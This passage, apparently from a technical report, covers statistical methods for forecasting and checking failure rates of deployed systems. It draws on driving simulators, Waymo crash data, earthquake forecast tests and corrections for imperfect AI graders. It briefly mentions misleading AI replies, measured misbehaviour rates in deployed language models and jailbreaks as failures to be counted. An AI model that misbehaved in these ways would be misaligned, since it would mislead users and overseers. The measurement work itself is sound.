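Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, tried to correct this with a simulator called NeuralNDE. They fitted it to data from a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. They took crash data from police reports from 2016 to 2020. Drivers there crash about once every 5,100 miles, roughly 100 times the national rate of reported crashes, so the roundabout is an unusually good place to collect crash data.

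The simulator advances in steps of 0.4 seconds:

1. A neural network predicts a range of next movements for all the vehicles together, based on the previous two seconds, and the simulator draws one at random.
2. If no vehicles would collide, they make those movements.
3. If two would collide, the simulator allows the crash with a small probability that depends on the type of crash.
4. Otherwise a second network changes their movements, as if a force were pushing the vehicles apart.

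During training, another network learns to distinguish simulated journeys from recorded ones, which makes the first network less likely to drift into odd behaviour such as leaving the road.

Yan and colleagues set the probability in step 3 by trial and correction. After each run they calculated

new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate.

If allowing 1% of predicted crashes produces four times the real crash rate, the next run allows 0.25%, and the process repeats until the simulated and real rates match. A second adjustment corrects the proportions of crash types. If rear-end crashes make up 40% of simulated crashes but only 20% of real ones, the simulator halves their probability.

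After about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues had tuned the simulator to produce this match, so it is less informative than the other comparisons.

| Statistic | How the simulator got it |
|---|---|
| Crash rate | Tuned to the real rate |
| Mix of crash types | Tuned to police reports |
| Crash severity | Not tuned, but checked against police reports from the same site |
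| Distances between vehicles in near-misses | Not tuned directly |
| Time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it | Not tuned directly |
| Ordinary speeds, distances and giving way | Learned from recorded driving |

Yan and colleagues report a close match on every row. The near-miss results may be the best evidence for the method, because step 4 turns most predicted crashes into near-misses. If the second network corrected vehicles unrealistically, the simulator would probably produce the wrong number of near-misses. The severity result is not fully independent evidence, because severity depends partly on the type of crash, and the mix of types was tuned.

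All the crash data came from one roundabout. Yan and colleagues also modelled a roundabout in Germany, but only to check normal driving. When they joined a roundabout to an intersection to show that the method could cover a road network, they used traffic generated by the simulator SUMO as the ground truth. They also note that people may drive differently around an automated car. NeuralNDE therefore shows that a simulator can reproduce how often people crash at a well-studied site, which is a necessary step towards predicting how often a new automated car would crash.

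### Adding human error

Few places have recordings as detailed as Ann Arbor's. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead uses TeraSim, a simulator in which drivers follow standard crash-free rules but occasionally make human errors. The researchers used five years of Michigan crash data to set the probabilities of these errors, so that the simulated crashes matched real ones in overall rate, type and location.

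A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), gives the calculation. If error i has probability pᵢ and contributes Aₖᵢ to crashes of type k, the simulated frequency of that type is

Σᵢ Aₖᵢ × pᵢ.

The program finds the error probabilities that bring the simulated frequencies as close as possible to the real ones. Doubling the probability of an error only approximately doubles the crashes it causes, so the researchers rerun the simulator with the new probabilities and repeat the adjustment.

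*TeraSim* (2025) then used the simulator to test the route-planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source automated driver. In about 6,000 runs, Autoware crashed once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as an average human. The test gave it perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so none of the crashes were caused by faulty sensing. A simulator tuned to human crashes could still be wrong about a machine's, so checking the estimate would require Autoware's crash rate on comparable real roads. *TeraSim* nevertheless presents the result as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates.

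### Did Waymo predict its own crash rate?

Waymo was using the term "simulated deployments" years before OpenAI applied the idea to chatbots. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes two ways of estimating how often a new version of its software would crash without a human driver:

- In the first, the new software drives through recorded journeys in simulation. This is fast enough to cover a huge number of miles.
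- In the second, it drives a real car with a human supervisor. Waymo simulates only what would have happened after the supervisor took over. This covers fewer miles, but most of the driving is real.

Both need a model of how other people react, because their recorded behaviour no longer applies once the simulated car departs from the recording. Simulation produces collisions but not injuries, so Waymo estimates the severity of each collision before comparing the rates with those of human drivers.

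Waymo doesn't appear to have published a predicted crash rate for a driverless service before measuring the real one. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced twelve criteria for judging whether a new deployment is ready, and Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe that judgement as an assessment of the remaining risk. Outsiders can learn how the process works, but they can't check its forecasts against real results as they can with OpenAI's.

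The nearest substitute comes from 6.1 million miles of automated driving in 2019. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in simulations of what would have followed if a supervisor had not taken over. That is 7.7 contacts per million miles, compared with 20 in Waymo's first million miles with no one at the wheel.

The real rate was 2.6 times the earlier one, but this is a poor test of the simulation because Waymo hadn't offered the earlier rate as a forecast and both counts include trivial bumps. Nine of the 20 driverless contacts caused no damage, and 11 involved a stationary Waymo car. Neither study provides much evidence about injuries. At the national rate, a million miles would produce fewer than one reported injury, so it is unsurprising that the driverless cars had none over that distance.

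In another study, Waymo put its software into simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. These results suggest that the software would prevent many of the fatal crashes that human drivers have, but they don't give a crash rate. The reconstructions can't include crashes that only an automated car would cause.

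### What happened on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with estimates of how many human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
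| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is right, the improvement is still at least about 85% after allowing for sampling error. The benchmark is harder to estimate than the count. Waymo excludes human crashes on motorways, weights the rest towards the districts where it drives most, and raises the figure for minor injuries because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

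Independent work supports the direction of the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that Waymo cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS had to judge which of Waymo's many minor contacts would have led to a police report, and it couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash across companies without using mileage, so it can't estimate how often any of them crash.

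Crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% in the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of intersection crashes was 96% below the benchmark, but its rate of these front-to-rear crashes was only 48% below. A simulator with the human mix of crash types could therefore be accurate for human drivers and still mislead a developer about an automated driver.

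A simulation that predicts Waymo's crash rate in a new city would need to beat the simple forecast that the rate will be the same as in Phoenix. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rates are similar, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. Applying Waymo's 71% improvement over human drivers in Phoenix to San Francisco would have predicted 1.9, almost three times too high. Assuming the Phoenix rate would have been much closer, and that rate is also within a factor of about 1.5 of Waymo's actual rates in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison is rough because the rates cover different periods and several versions of the software, but a forecast of no change is still a strong baseline, as it was with GPT-5.4.

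### When simulation counts as evidence

Regulators now accept credible simulation as part of the case for a driverless car. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring the cars after approval. They must also show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

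A companion UN regulation combines simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, explains that the regulation relies on this overall assurance instead of explicit performance targets. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, also require a credibility assessment of virtual tools.

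Before Waymo's engineers trust a simulated emergency stop, they brake a real car in the same way on a closed track and compare the two. This validates the simulated physics of the car, but a track test can't measure how often another driver will pull out in front of it. The monitoring that the UN rules require could eventually supply that kind of evidence, if manufacturers record their predicted crash rates before launch.

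### What language models share with cars

Much of what makes driving simulators testable has no equivalent for a chatbot.

| | Driving | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what can happen next | Braking, steering and momentum | No physical law limits what a user types |
| What counts as a failure | Two vehicles touch | A grader judges the reply |
| Unit of use | A mile | A message, conversation or task of any length |
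| Outside record | Police reports and mandatory crash reports | Mostly the developer's private logs |

Physical limits are especially useful because they let NeuralNDE estimate the severity of crashes that aren't in its data, using conservation of momentum. The harm from a bad AI answer, by contrast, depends on what the user does with it. Crashes can also be counted without judging whether the car had detected the danger, whereas the count of misleading replies in OpenAI's forecasts depended partly on a grader's reading of the model's private reasoning.

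Human benchmarks are also scarcer for chatbots than for self-driving cars. Waymo can compare its cars' crashes with those of people driving the same distance in the same city, but most chatbot services have no data on how often a human adviser would give the same harmful answer.

Estimating crash rates and estimating AI failure rates are otherwise similar problems. Severe failures are rare in both, and only the operator knows how much the system was used. People react to what the system does, so a simulated driver who gives way too readily causes the same kind of error as a simulated customer who is too polite. A developer can also tune either kind of simulator to match past failures without learning whether it will predict new ones.

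Simulating a chatbot's deployment is easier than simulating driving in one respect, because it requires no model of how people react until the user's next message. A driving simulation requires one as soon as the simulated car does something different from the recorded car, such as braking a moment earlier.

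## Checking a simulated history against reality

Researchers could check the Ann Arbor roundabout simulator against police reports because drivers crash there often. But an operator usually wants a synthetic log in order to estimate the chance of a year worse than any so far, and no real record is long enough to check that estimate directly.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose a generator overstates the return period of a disastrous year by a factor of ten, giving 250 years instead of 25. The chance that ten real years pass without a disaster is 0.96^10, or 66%, so the operator will probably see no sign of the error. A disaster in that time would be good evidence against the generator, under which the chance of one is only 4%.

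Ruling out the higher rate takes even longer. By the rule of three, applied to years instead of conversations, it takes a quiet run about three times as long as the return period. For a return period of 25 years, the exact calculation at the 5% level gives about 73 years.

| True return period | Chance of ten years without the event | Event-free years needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% | 13 |
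| 10 years | 35% | 28 |
| 25 years | 66% | 73 |
| 100 years | 90% | 298 |
| 250 years | 96% | 747 |

Rates per reply are easier to check than rates per year, because a busy service produces even very rare failures many times a year, if someone can recognise them. The figures an operator can't check directly are those about whole years, such as the chance of a damaging cluster or the cost of the worst incident. The operator can only check the parts of the synthetic log that real data cover. A generator that fails this check is unlikely to be right about the tail, but one that passes may still be wrong, since the two cost curves agreed until the tail and at least one of them was wrong there.

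### Holding back part of the record

The most direct check uses real data that the generator has never seen:

1. Fit the generator to the earlier part of the real record and put the later part aside.
2. Choose a few quantities to compare before looking at the later part.
3. Generate several thousand synthetic logs, each as long as the later part.
4. See where the real value of each quantity falls among the synthetic ones.

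The operator should split the conversations by date, fitting the generator on the earlier ones and testing it on the later ones. With a random split, the same faulty update could affect both halves, and the generator would already have learned from the problem it was supposed to predict. The operator should also compare only a few quantities, because even with a perfect generator, the real value would fall outside the 95% range for about one quantity in 20.

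Suppose the operator holds back one year, for which the generator predicts 400 minor failures and 2.5 serious incidents, all independent.

| Quantity in the held-back year | Middle 95% of synthetic logs |
|---|---|
| Minor failures | 361 to 439 |
| Variance of the weekly counts of minor failures, divided by their mean | 0.65 to 1.42 |
| Of 40 failures with a known cost, number above the generator's 90th percentile | 1 to 8 |
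| Serious incidents | 0 to 6 |

If minor failures were 20% more common than predicted, the check in the first row would detect this about 97% of the time. The second row tests for clustering, since a faulty update that causes a bad week raises the variance. The last row is nearly useless because even if serious incidents were twice as frequent as predicted, at five a year, the count would stay within the range 76% of the time.

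Near-misses are useful here because they are far more common than failures. An operator can count the real replies whose risk score passes some level and compare that count with the same count from the synthetic logs. This comparison is evidence about failures only to the extent that near-misses and failures have the same causes, so it could miss a new jailbreak.

### Looking for the real record among synthetic ones

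An operator with too little real data to set some aside for testing can cut a long synthetic log into pieces as long as the real record and check whether the real record would be unusual among them.

Pascual-Sánchez, Álvarez-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Dependence of Seismic Hazard Assessment on the Observation Time Interval*, did this for a system of faults in south-eastern Spain. The real earthquake catalogue there begins in 1048, but individual faults can go several thousand years between large earthquakes. The researchers drew 10,000 pieces of 1,000 years, starting at random dates, from a million-year catalogue produced by a physics-based simulator. A million years contain only 1,000 separate pieces of that length, so many of the 10,000 overlap and together provide less information than 10,000 independent records would.

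The largest earthquake in each piece ranged from magnitude 5.3 to 7.6, with one cluster of values around 6.3 and a bigger one around 7.3. The researchers also calculated the seismic hazard from each of 100 pieces as if it were the only record available. In the city of Murcia, the estimated shaking with a 500-year return period ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 times the acceleration of gravity. Even a thousand years of perfect records could therefore give engineers estimates that differ by a factor of two, depending on which thousand years the records covered.

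The real catalogue's total seismic moment, a measure of the combined size of all its earthquakes, was 1.8 × 10^19 newton-metres. This fell within the range of the 100 simulated pieces, which had a median of 3.2 × 10^19. But that range was wide, from 1 × 10^19 to 41 × 10^19, so a simulator that released twice or half as much moment would probably have passed too.

The real record also implied a lower hazard than most of the pieces. Pascual-Sánchez and colleagues think it probably contains fewer large earthquakes than the long-run average, though they accept that the simulator may produce too much activity, partly because it assumes the faults never slip without causing earthquakes. The comparison can't show which explanation is right. In their published reviews of the study (2026), the referees Chung-Han Chan and Francesco Visini called its quantitative validation limited and warned against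 treating the simulator as the truth. Visini added that all the pieces came from the same faults and slip rates, so the spread between them mainly reflects chance and doesn't include what this report calls model error.

For the AI service with five incidents in two years, the operator could pair 10,000 simulated years into 5,000 two-year records. Comparing the number of incidents would be pointless because the operator set the generator's rate from the real count, but the timing of the incidents is still worth comparing. If three of the five fell in the same calendar month, the operator could check how many of the simulated records with five incidents also have three in one month. Under the Poisson generator, only 1.6% would, which is fairly strong evidence that incidents cluster, even from a record this short. The 1.6% is a fair measure only if the operator chose the pattern before seeing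 the dates, since any five dates will look odd in some respect.

### Forecasts on the record

Both of these checks use data that already exist, so a modeller can adjust the generator until it passes. Earthquake forecasters guard against this through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international programme that collects forecasts before the earthquakes happen. From August 2007 to August 2018, its servers ran 27 models without human intervention and produced 51,625 forecasts of the next day's earthquakes in California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that followed.

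The simplest comparison is the count test:

1. Add up the number of earthquakes that the model forecast over all its days.
2. Take a Poisson distribution with that number as its mean, and find its middle 95%.
3. Pass the model if the real number falls inside.

One model forecast 678 earthquakes, with a passing range of about 627 to 729. The real number was 579, so the model failed. Only two of the 21 models for this size of earthquake passed.

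Earthquakes set off other earthquakes, so their counts vary much more than a Poisson distribution allows. Bayona and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a negative binomial distribution, which was used earlier to describe clustered incidents. They kept each model's forecast as the mean and took the variance from California's historical catalogue, and 20 of the 21 passed. For the model that forecast 678, the range would include 579 if the variance were at least about four times the mean.

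The second result is a fairer test of the models, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts gave only averages, so the testers added the extra variance themselves, and the wider range made it easier for the observed numbers to fall inside. The result does show that most models had roughly the right long-run average, which is a real achievement over periods of up to 11 years with fixed settings.

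A forecast can also get the total right but be badly wrong on the most important days. Every model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major bursts of activity began. Over the following two weeks, more than 80% of the models generally agreed with the daily counts, although the forecasts stayed too low for the first two days after the largest earthquake. A generator could likewise get the yearly total right and still miss every bad week, so an AI operator should score it by the week as well as by the year.

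Forecasts made of synthetic logs can be tested without choosing between distributions, because the real count can be ranked directly among the simulated counts, which already include the model's own clustering. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) tested a model whose forecast for each day consists of 100,000 synthetic earthquake catalogues. The simulated counts generally agreed with the real ones, but swarms, which have no single main earthquake, were harder to forecast. The researchers ran the model after the fact, giving it only the earthquakes from before each day. This is a weaker safeguard than publishing forecasts in advance, because the modellers could already know what had happened.

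CSEP also compares each model's score with that of a simple model that forecasts the same rates every day. For each small area of the map, a forecast of λ earthquakes scores ln(1 − e^(−λ)) if at least one occurs and −λ if none does. An operator could score forecasts for each kind of failure in each week the same way. Suppose the generator forecasts 0.02 failures of some kind each week and the constant forecast is 0.005. Relative to the constant forecast, the generator loses 0.015 points in every week without a failure and gains about 1.4 in a week with one, so it scores higher overall if failures occur more often than about once in 93 weeks. Because a single failure can decide the result, comparing forecasts of rare failures takes a long time. For models that forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, the two comparison periods in Bayona and colleagues' supplementary material contained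 13 such earthquakes in total.

OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 followed the same principle, but the company ran the simulation, the graders and the scoring itself, whereas CSEP separates those jobs.

### When most of the flags are false

Seismometers rarely record a magnitude 4 earthquake that didn't happen, but the graders that count AI failures often make mistakes. When failures are rare, even an excellent grader produces mostly false alarms. If one reply in a million is a failure, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000 will raise about 11 false alarms for every failure it catches.

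| In a billion replies | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless replies | 999,999,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1 billion | 10,900 |

The grader reports 10.9 failures per million, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of its flags are false.

When most flagged replies are false alarms, an inaccurate generator can seem accurate. If a simulation contained only a third as many real failures as the deployment, the same grader would flag about 10.3 replies per million in the simulation and 10.9 in the deployment, a difference of less than 6%.

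Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI graders. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of replies it flags is then

p = sθ + f(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

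With the numbers above, this gives exactly one in a million. But it subtracts two almost equal numbers, 10.9 and 10, so a small error in f causes a much larger error in the result.

| False-alarm rate used, per million | Corrected failure rate, per million |
|---|---|
| 9 | 2.1 |
| 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 (correct) | 1.0 |
| 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 11 | Below zero |

An error in s is much less serious. Using 80% instead of 90% would raise the answer by only about 12%.

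To estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 50%, the operator would have to know the false-alarm rate f to within 4.5%. That takes about 490 false alarms, and so about 49 million replies already known to be harmless. A standard error of 10% would take 1.2 billion such replies. Calibration sets are usually far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and measured the grader's error rates on 70 similar pairs and 94 different ones. The paper then redrew both error rates and resampled the data 10,000 times, applying the correction each time, so that the final interval included the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. This method is sound for common outcomes, but 94 harmless replies would be far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

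Having people review the flagged replies takes far less work. If they read a random 1,000 of the 10,900, they should find about 83 real failures. That implies about 900 real failures among all the flagged replies, with a standard error of roughly 10%. Dividing by s gives an estimate of 1,000 failures in the billion replies.

Reviewing flags doesn't reveal what the grader missed, so s still has to be estimated from known failures, which may be easier to catch than unknown ones. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a customer-service grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which left no flags for the correction to use. With a grader like that, a million replies without a flag count as only 200,000 properly checked ones, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of 15 failures per million instead of 3.

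The correction also assumes that s and f stay the same wherever the operator uses the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for cases where one calibration set is used for several models. A new model that phrases its refusals differently could easily change f by 10%, enough to double the corrected rate or make it negative.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small real sample

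An operator can use real data to correct a simulation as well as to pass or fail it. The method needs some cases with both a real and a simulated result. Statisticians have long used this idea, which they call control variates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. In each of their applications, treating the predictions as real data gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

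In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses, the estimate is

R + λ(S − S₀),

where R is the real failure rate in the paired cases, S₀ the simulated rate in those same cases, and S the simulated rate in a much larger set of other cases. The number λ sets how far to trust the simulation. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, however biased the simulator, provided that both sets of cases are random samples of the same traffic.

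Suppose an operator tries 1,000 tasks both for real and in simulation. An agent fails 50 of them for real and 40 in simulation, including 30 that it fails both times. In another 100,000 simulated tasks, it fails 4.6%. With λ = 1, the estimate is

5.0% + (4.6% − 4.0%) = 5.6%.

The simulator underestimates the failure rate by one percentage point, which R − S₀ corrects. The 1,000 tasks also seem to have been slightly easier than usual, which S − S₀ corrects. Combining the real and simulated results reduces the standard error to 0.55 percentage points, from 0.69 with the real results alone.

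Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the best λ and the variance that results. With n paired cases, k simulated ones and a correlation of r between the real and simulated results, the variance is

(V/n) × (1 − r² × k/(k + n)),

where V is the variance of a single real result. In the example r is 0.66 and the best λ is 0.72, giving an estimate of 5.4% with a standard error of 0.52 points. The operator would have needed about 1,740 real tasks to do as well without simulation. More simulated tasks would hardly help, because the variance can never fall below 1 − r² of its original value.

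The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation.

| Test | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Car's distance from other vehicles at intersections | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower |
| Robot arm handling unfamiliar objects | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Second robot arm program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Four-legged robot's speed | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
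| Second robot arm program, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The car and the four-legged robot come from Luo and colleagues. In the best case, 138 real episodes with matching simulations were as informative as 807 real episodes alone. The robot arm comes from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, in which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired 60 real trials with simulated ones. They saved fewer real trials than r² would suggest, probably because they used cautious intervals that stay valid for small samples. In one test they used up to 50,000 simulated trials, but the interval stopped shrinking at about 5,000.

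A chatbot operator can create pairs of real and simulated replies by running the simulation on prefixes from live conversations. Even if the simulator is perfect, failures in the two sets of replies might be only weakly correlated, because replies are partly random. If one prefix in 1,000 causes a failure 10% of the time and the rest never do, the real and simulated replies to a prefix will rarely both fail. Badithela and colleagues had a similar problem with their robot, and averaged 20 simulated attempts for each real one. Averaging helps, but in the chatbot example even knowing the exact risk of every prefix would reduce the variance by only about 10%.

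The method is unreliable when the real sample contains no failures. Suppose the operator has 10,000 pairs with no failure in either the real or the simulated reply, and another 10 million simulated replies with 200 failures. With λ = 1, the estimate is 20 failures per million, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 17 to 23. But R and S₀ are both zero, so the real data do not correct the estimate, and the interval reflects only the simulation's sampling error. By the rule of three, 10,000 real replies without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 300 per million. If the operator instead estimates λ from the data, the measured correlation is zero, so λ and the estimated failure rate are also zero.

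Choosing which real cases to label can make a limited number of human labels more informative. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) label mostly the cases where a predictor's output is least certain, then weight the results to correct for the selection, as in importance sampling. The estimate stays unbiased, but they found that the standard formula could understate its error when there were few labels, so they added a correction. To check for failures, an operator could send the replies with the highest risk scores to human reviewers more often. The sample would then be more likely to contain failures, but only of kinds that the risk score already picks up.

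## Estimates when deployment conditions change

A generator that passes every check against last year's record can still be wrong about next year, because the service may change. Users bring new kinds of work, the developer replaces the model, and attackers find new tricks. These changes affect the failure rate in different ways, so correcting for one may not correct for the others.

### Shares, rates and new uses

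Suppose an operator sorts traffic into uses, such as ordinary chat and agent tasks. If use i makes up a share wᵢ of the traffic and fails at a rate rᵢ, the overall failure rate is

R = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ.

The shares change when, for example, agent tasks become more popular. The rates change mostly because the developer has changed the model, its system prompt or a safeguard. The sum can also gain a term when a new tool or a new group of attackers creates a use that isn't in the record.

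A change in how much each type of use contributes to the total can greatly change the overall failure rate, even if the rate for each type stays the same. For example, if ordinary chat fails once in 10 million conversations and agent tasks fail once in 100,000, the overall failure rate rises as agent tasks make up a larger share of use.

| Agent tasks' share of traffic | Chat failures per billion | Agent failures per billion | Total | Overall rate |
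|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 199 | 1 in 5 million |
| 20% | 80 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 1 in 480,000 |

The overall rate rises more than tenfold, although the model is as reliable at each kind of work as before. If a new release halved the failure rate of agent tasks over the same period, the overall rate would still rise to 1,080 per billion, more than five times the old figure.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. On a hypothetical mix of 90% easier questions and 10% harder ones, it would score 87%, and with the proportions reversed, 59%. Real mixes are hard to measure. The paper notes that a full description of use would need frequencies for combinations of intent, language, expertise, document type and much else, and that deployment records have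 few examples of some important groups.

### What each remedy corrects

An operator can reweight old results by multiplying each use's logged failure rate by that use's new share of traffic and adding the products. The operator can also run the new model on old prefixes, as in deployment simulation.

| Change | Reweighting old results | Rerunning the new model on old prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of uses | Corrects for it | Keeps the old mix |
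| Failure rate within a use | Keeps the old rates | Measures the new rates |
| New kinds of use | Has no results to reweight | Has no prefixes to rerun |

When a release changes both the failure rates and the mix of uses, the operator needs to rerun the simulation with the new model, calculate a failure rate for each use, and weight those rates by each use's expected share of the deployment. The expected shares are partly guesswork, since a model that is better at agent tasks will probably be used for more of them.

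Reweighting also needs enough logged failures in the use that is growing. At the old mix, a million conversations include only 10,000 agent tasks and, on average, 0.1 agent failures. The operator would need about a billion conversations to collect 100 agent failures and measure their rate to within 10%. Reweighting also assumes that the tasks within each use stay the same. The first people to try a coding agent may be programmers who give it careful instructions, while later users may be less careful. Splitting the traffic into narrower groups helps, but leaves fewer examples in each.

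Neither remedy gives any information about a new kind of use, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge for old prefixes.

### Carrying clean tests over to a new mix

If the old tests produced no failures, they provide only an upper bound on the failure rate, with no measured rates to reweight. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows how that bound changes when the mix of situations changes. The paper deals with computer systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The system at the Sizewell B power station in England went through 5,000 simulated emergencies, and the standard calculation assumes that such tests contain each type of emergency in its real proportion.

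Suppose the operator has run nᵢ clean tests of use i. The chance of all the tests being clean is about e^(−Σ nᵢrᵢ), so with 95% confidence

Σ nᵢ × rᵢ ≤ 3.

The overall rate is Σ wᵢ × rᵢ. To find the highest overall rate that satisfies the limit, put all the risk in the use with the most traffic per test. This gives

R ≤ 3 × (largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ).

When the mix of tests matches the mix of real traffic, wᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every use, where N is the total number of tests, and the result is the rule of three. A million tests without a failure, 10,000 of them agent tasks, therefore give a ceiling of three failures per million for the old mix. When agent tasks reach 20% of traffic, the ceiling rises to 3 × 0.2/10,000, or 60 per million. Another 190,000 agent tests without a failure would lower it to three per million again.

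Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. When that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the ceiling on the failure rate rises about fortyfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25. Adding 300 tests of that class, a tenth of the original total, would have kept the ceiling to about 2.2 in 1,000. Extra tests of rare uses are therefore worth running when the operator suspects that one of those uses will grow. An operator who knows nothing about the future mix needs as many failure-free tests of each use as would otherwise have been enough for the whole service.

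Other researchers give partial weight to evidence gathered before the change. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a few beliefs instead of a complete prior, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit the beliefs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to an automated car that has driven safely through one winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter.

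With 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone, the method gives 84.4% confidence that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving hardly helps, because the assessor's stated beliefs limit how much it can add. The weak point is the assessor's 90% confidence that summer is safer than winter. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports that belief but doesn't establish how confident the assessor should be. An operator whose traffic is moving towards agent tasks could not reasonably claim that the new mix is no worse, so old evidence would add little confidence.

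The example also keeps the car's software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends rerunning such calculations after an update or a change in conditions, and checking how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

### Changes during one model's deployment

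OpenAI's data suggest that failure rates do not stay steady between model releases. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly misbehaviour rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the changes from each model to the next. The median variation was greater within a deployment than between successive models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger.

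The comparison has several confounders. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were live, which caused some of the variation within a deployment. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks. If they were spread evenly, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would have produced only one or two flags a week, and its weekly rate could easily have doubled or halved by chance. Williams and colleagues left out weeks with unusually small samples, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

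The result is still some evidence against reviewing an estimate only when a model is released. Williams and colleagues list other causes of change, including world events, new third-party connectors, seasonal habits and privacy updates that alter which conversations the developer may reuse.

### How much of the past to use

Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long window of past traffic because it covers more situations and evens out seasonal effects. They later suspected that a shorter, more recent window would have been better. The right length depends on how fast the failure rate changes and how many failures there are to count.

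Suppose the rate drifts by a fraction d each week and the log records k failures a week. Data from the last W weeks are W/2 weeks old on average, so drift puts the estimate off by about dW/2. The sampling error is 1/√(kW). The sum of their squares is smallest when

W³ = 2/(kd²).

With a drift of 2% a week, this gives the following windows.

| Failures logged per week | Best window | Error from drift | Sampling error |
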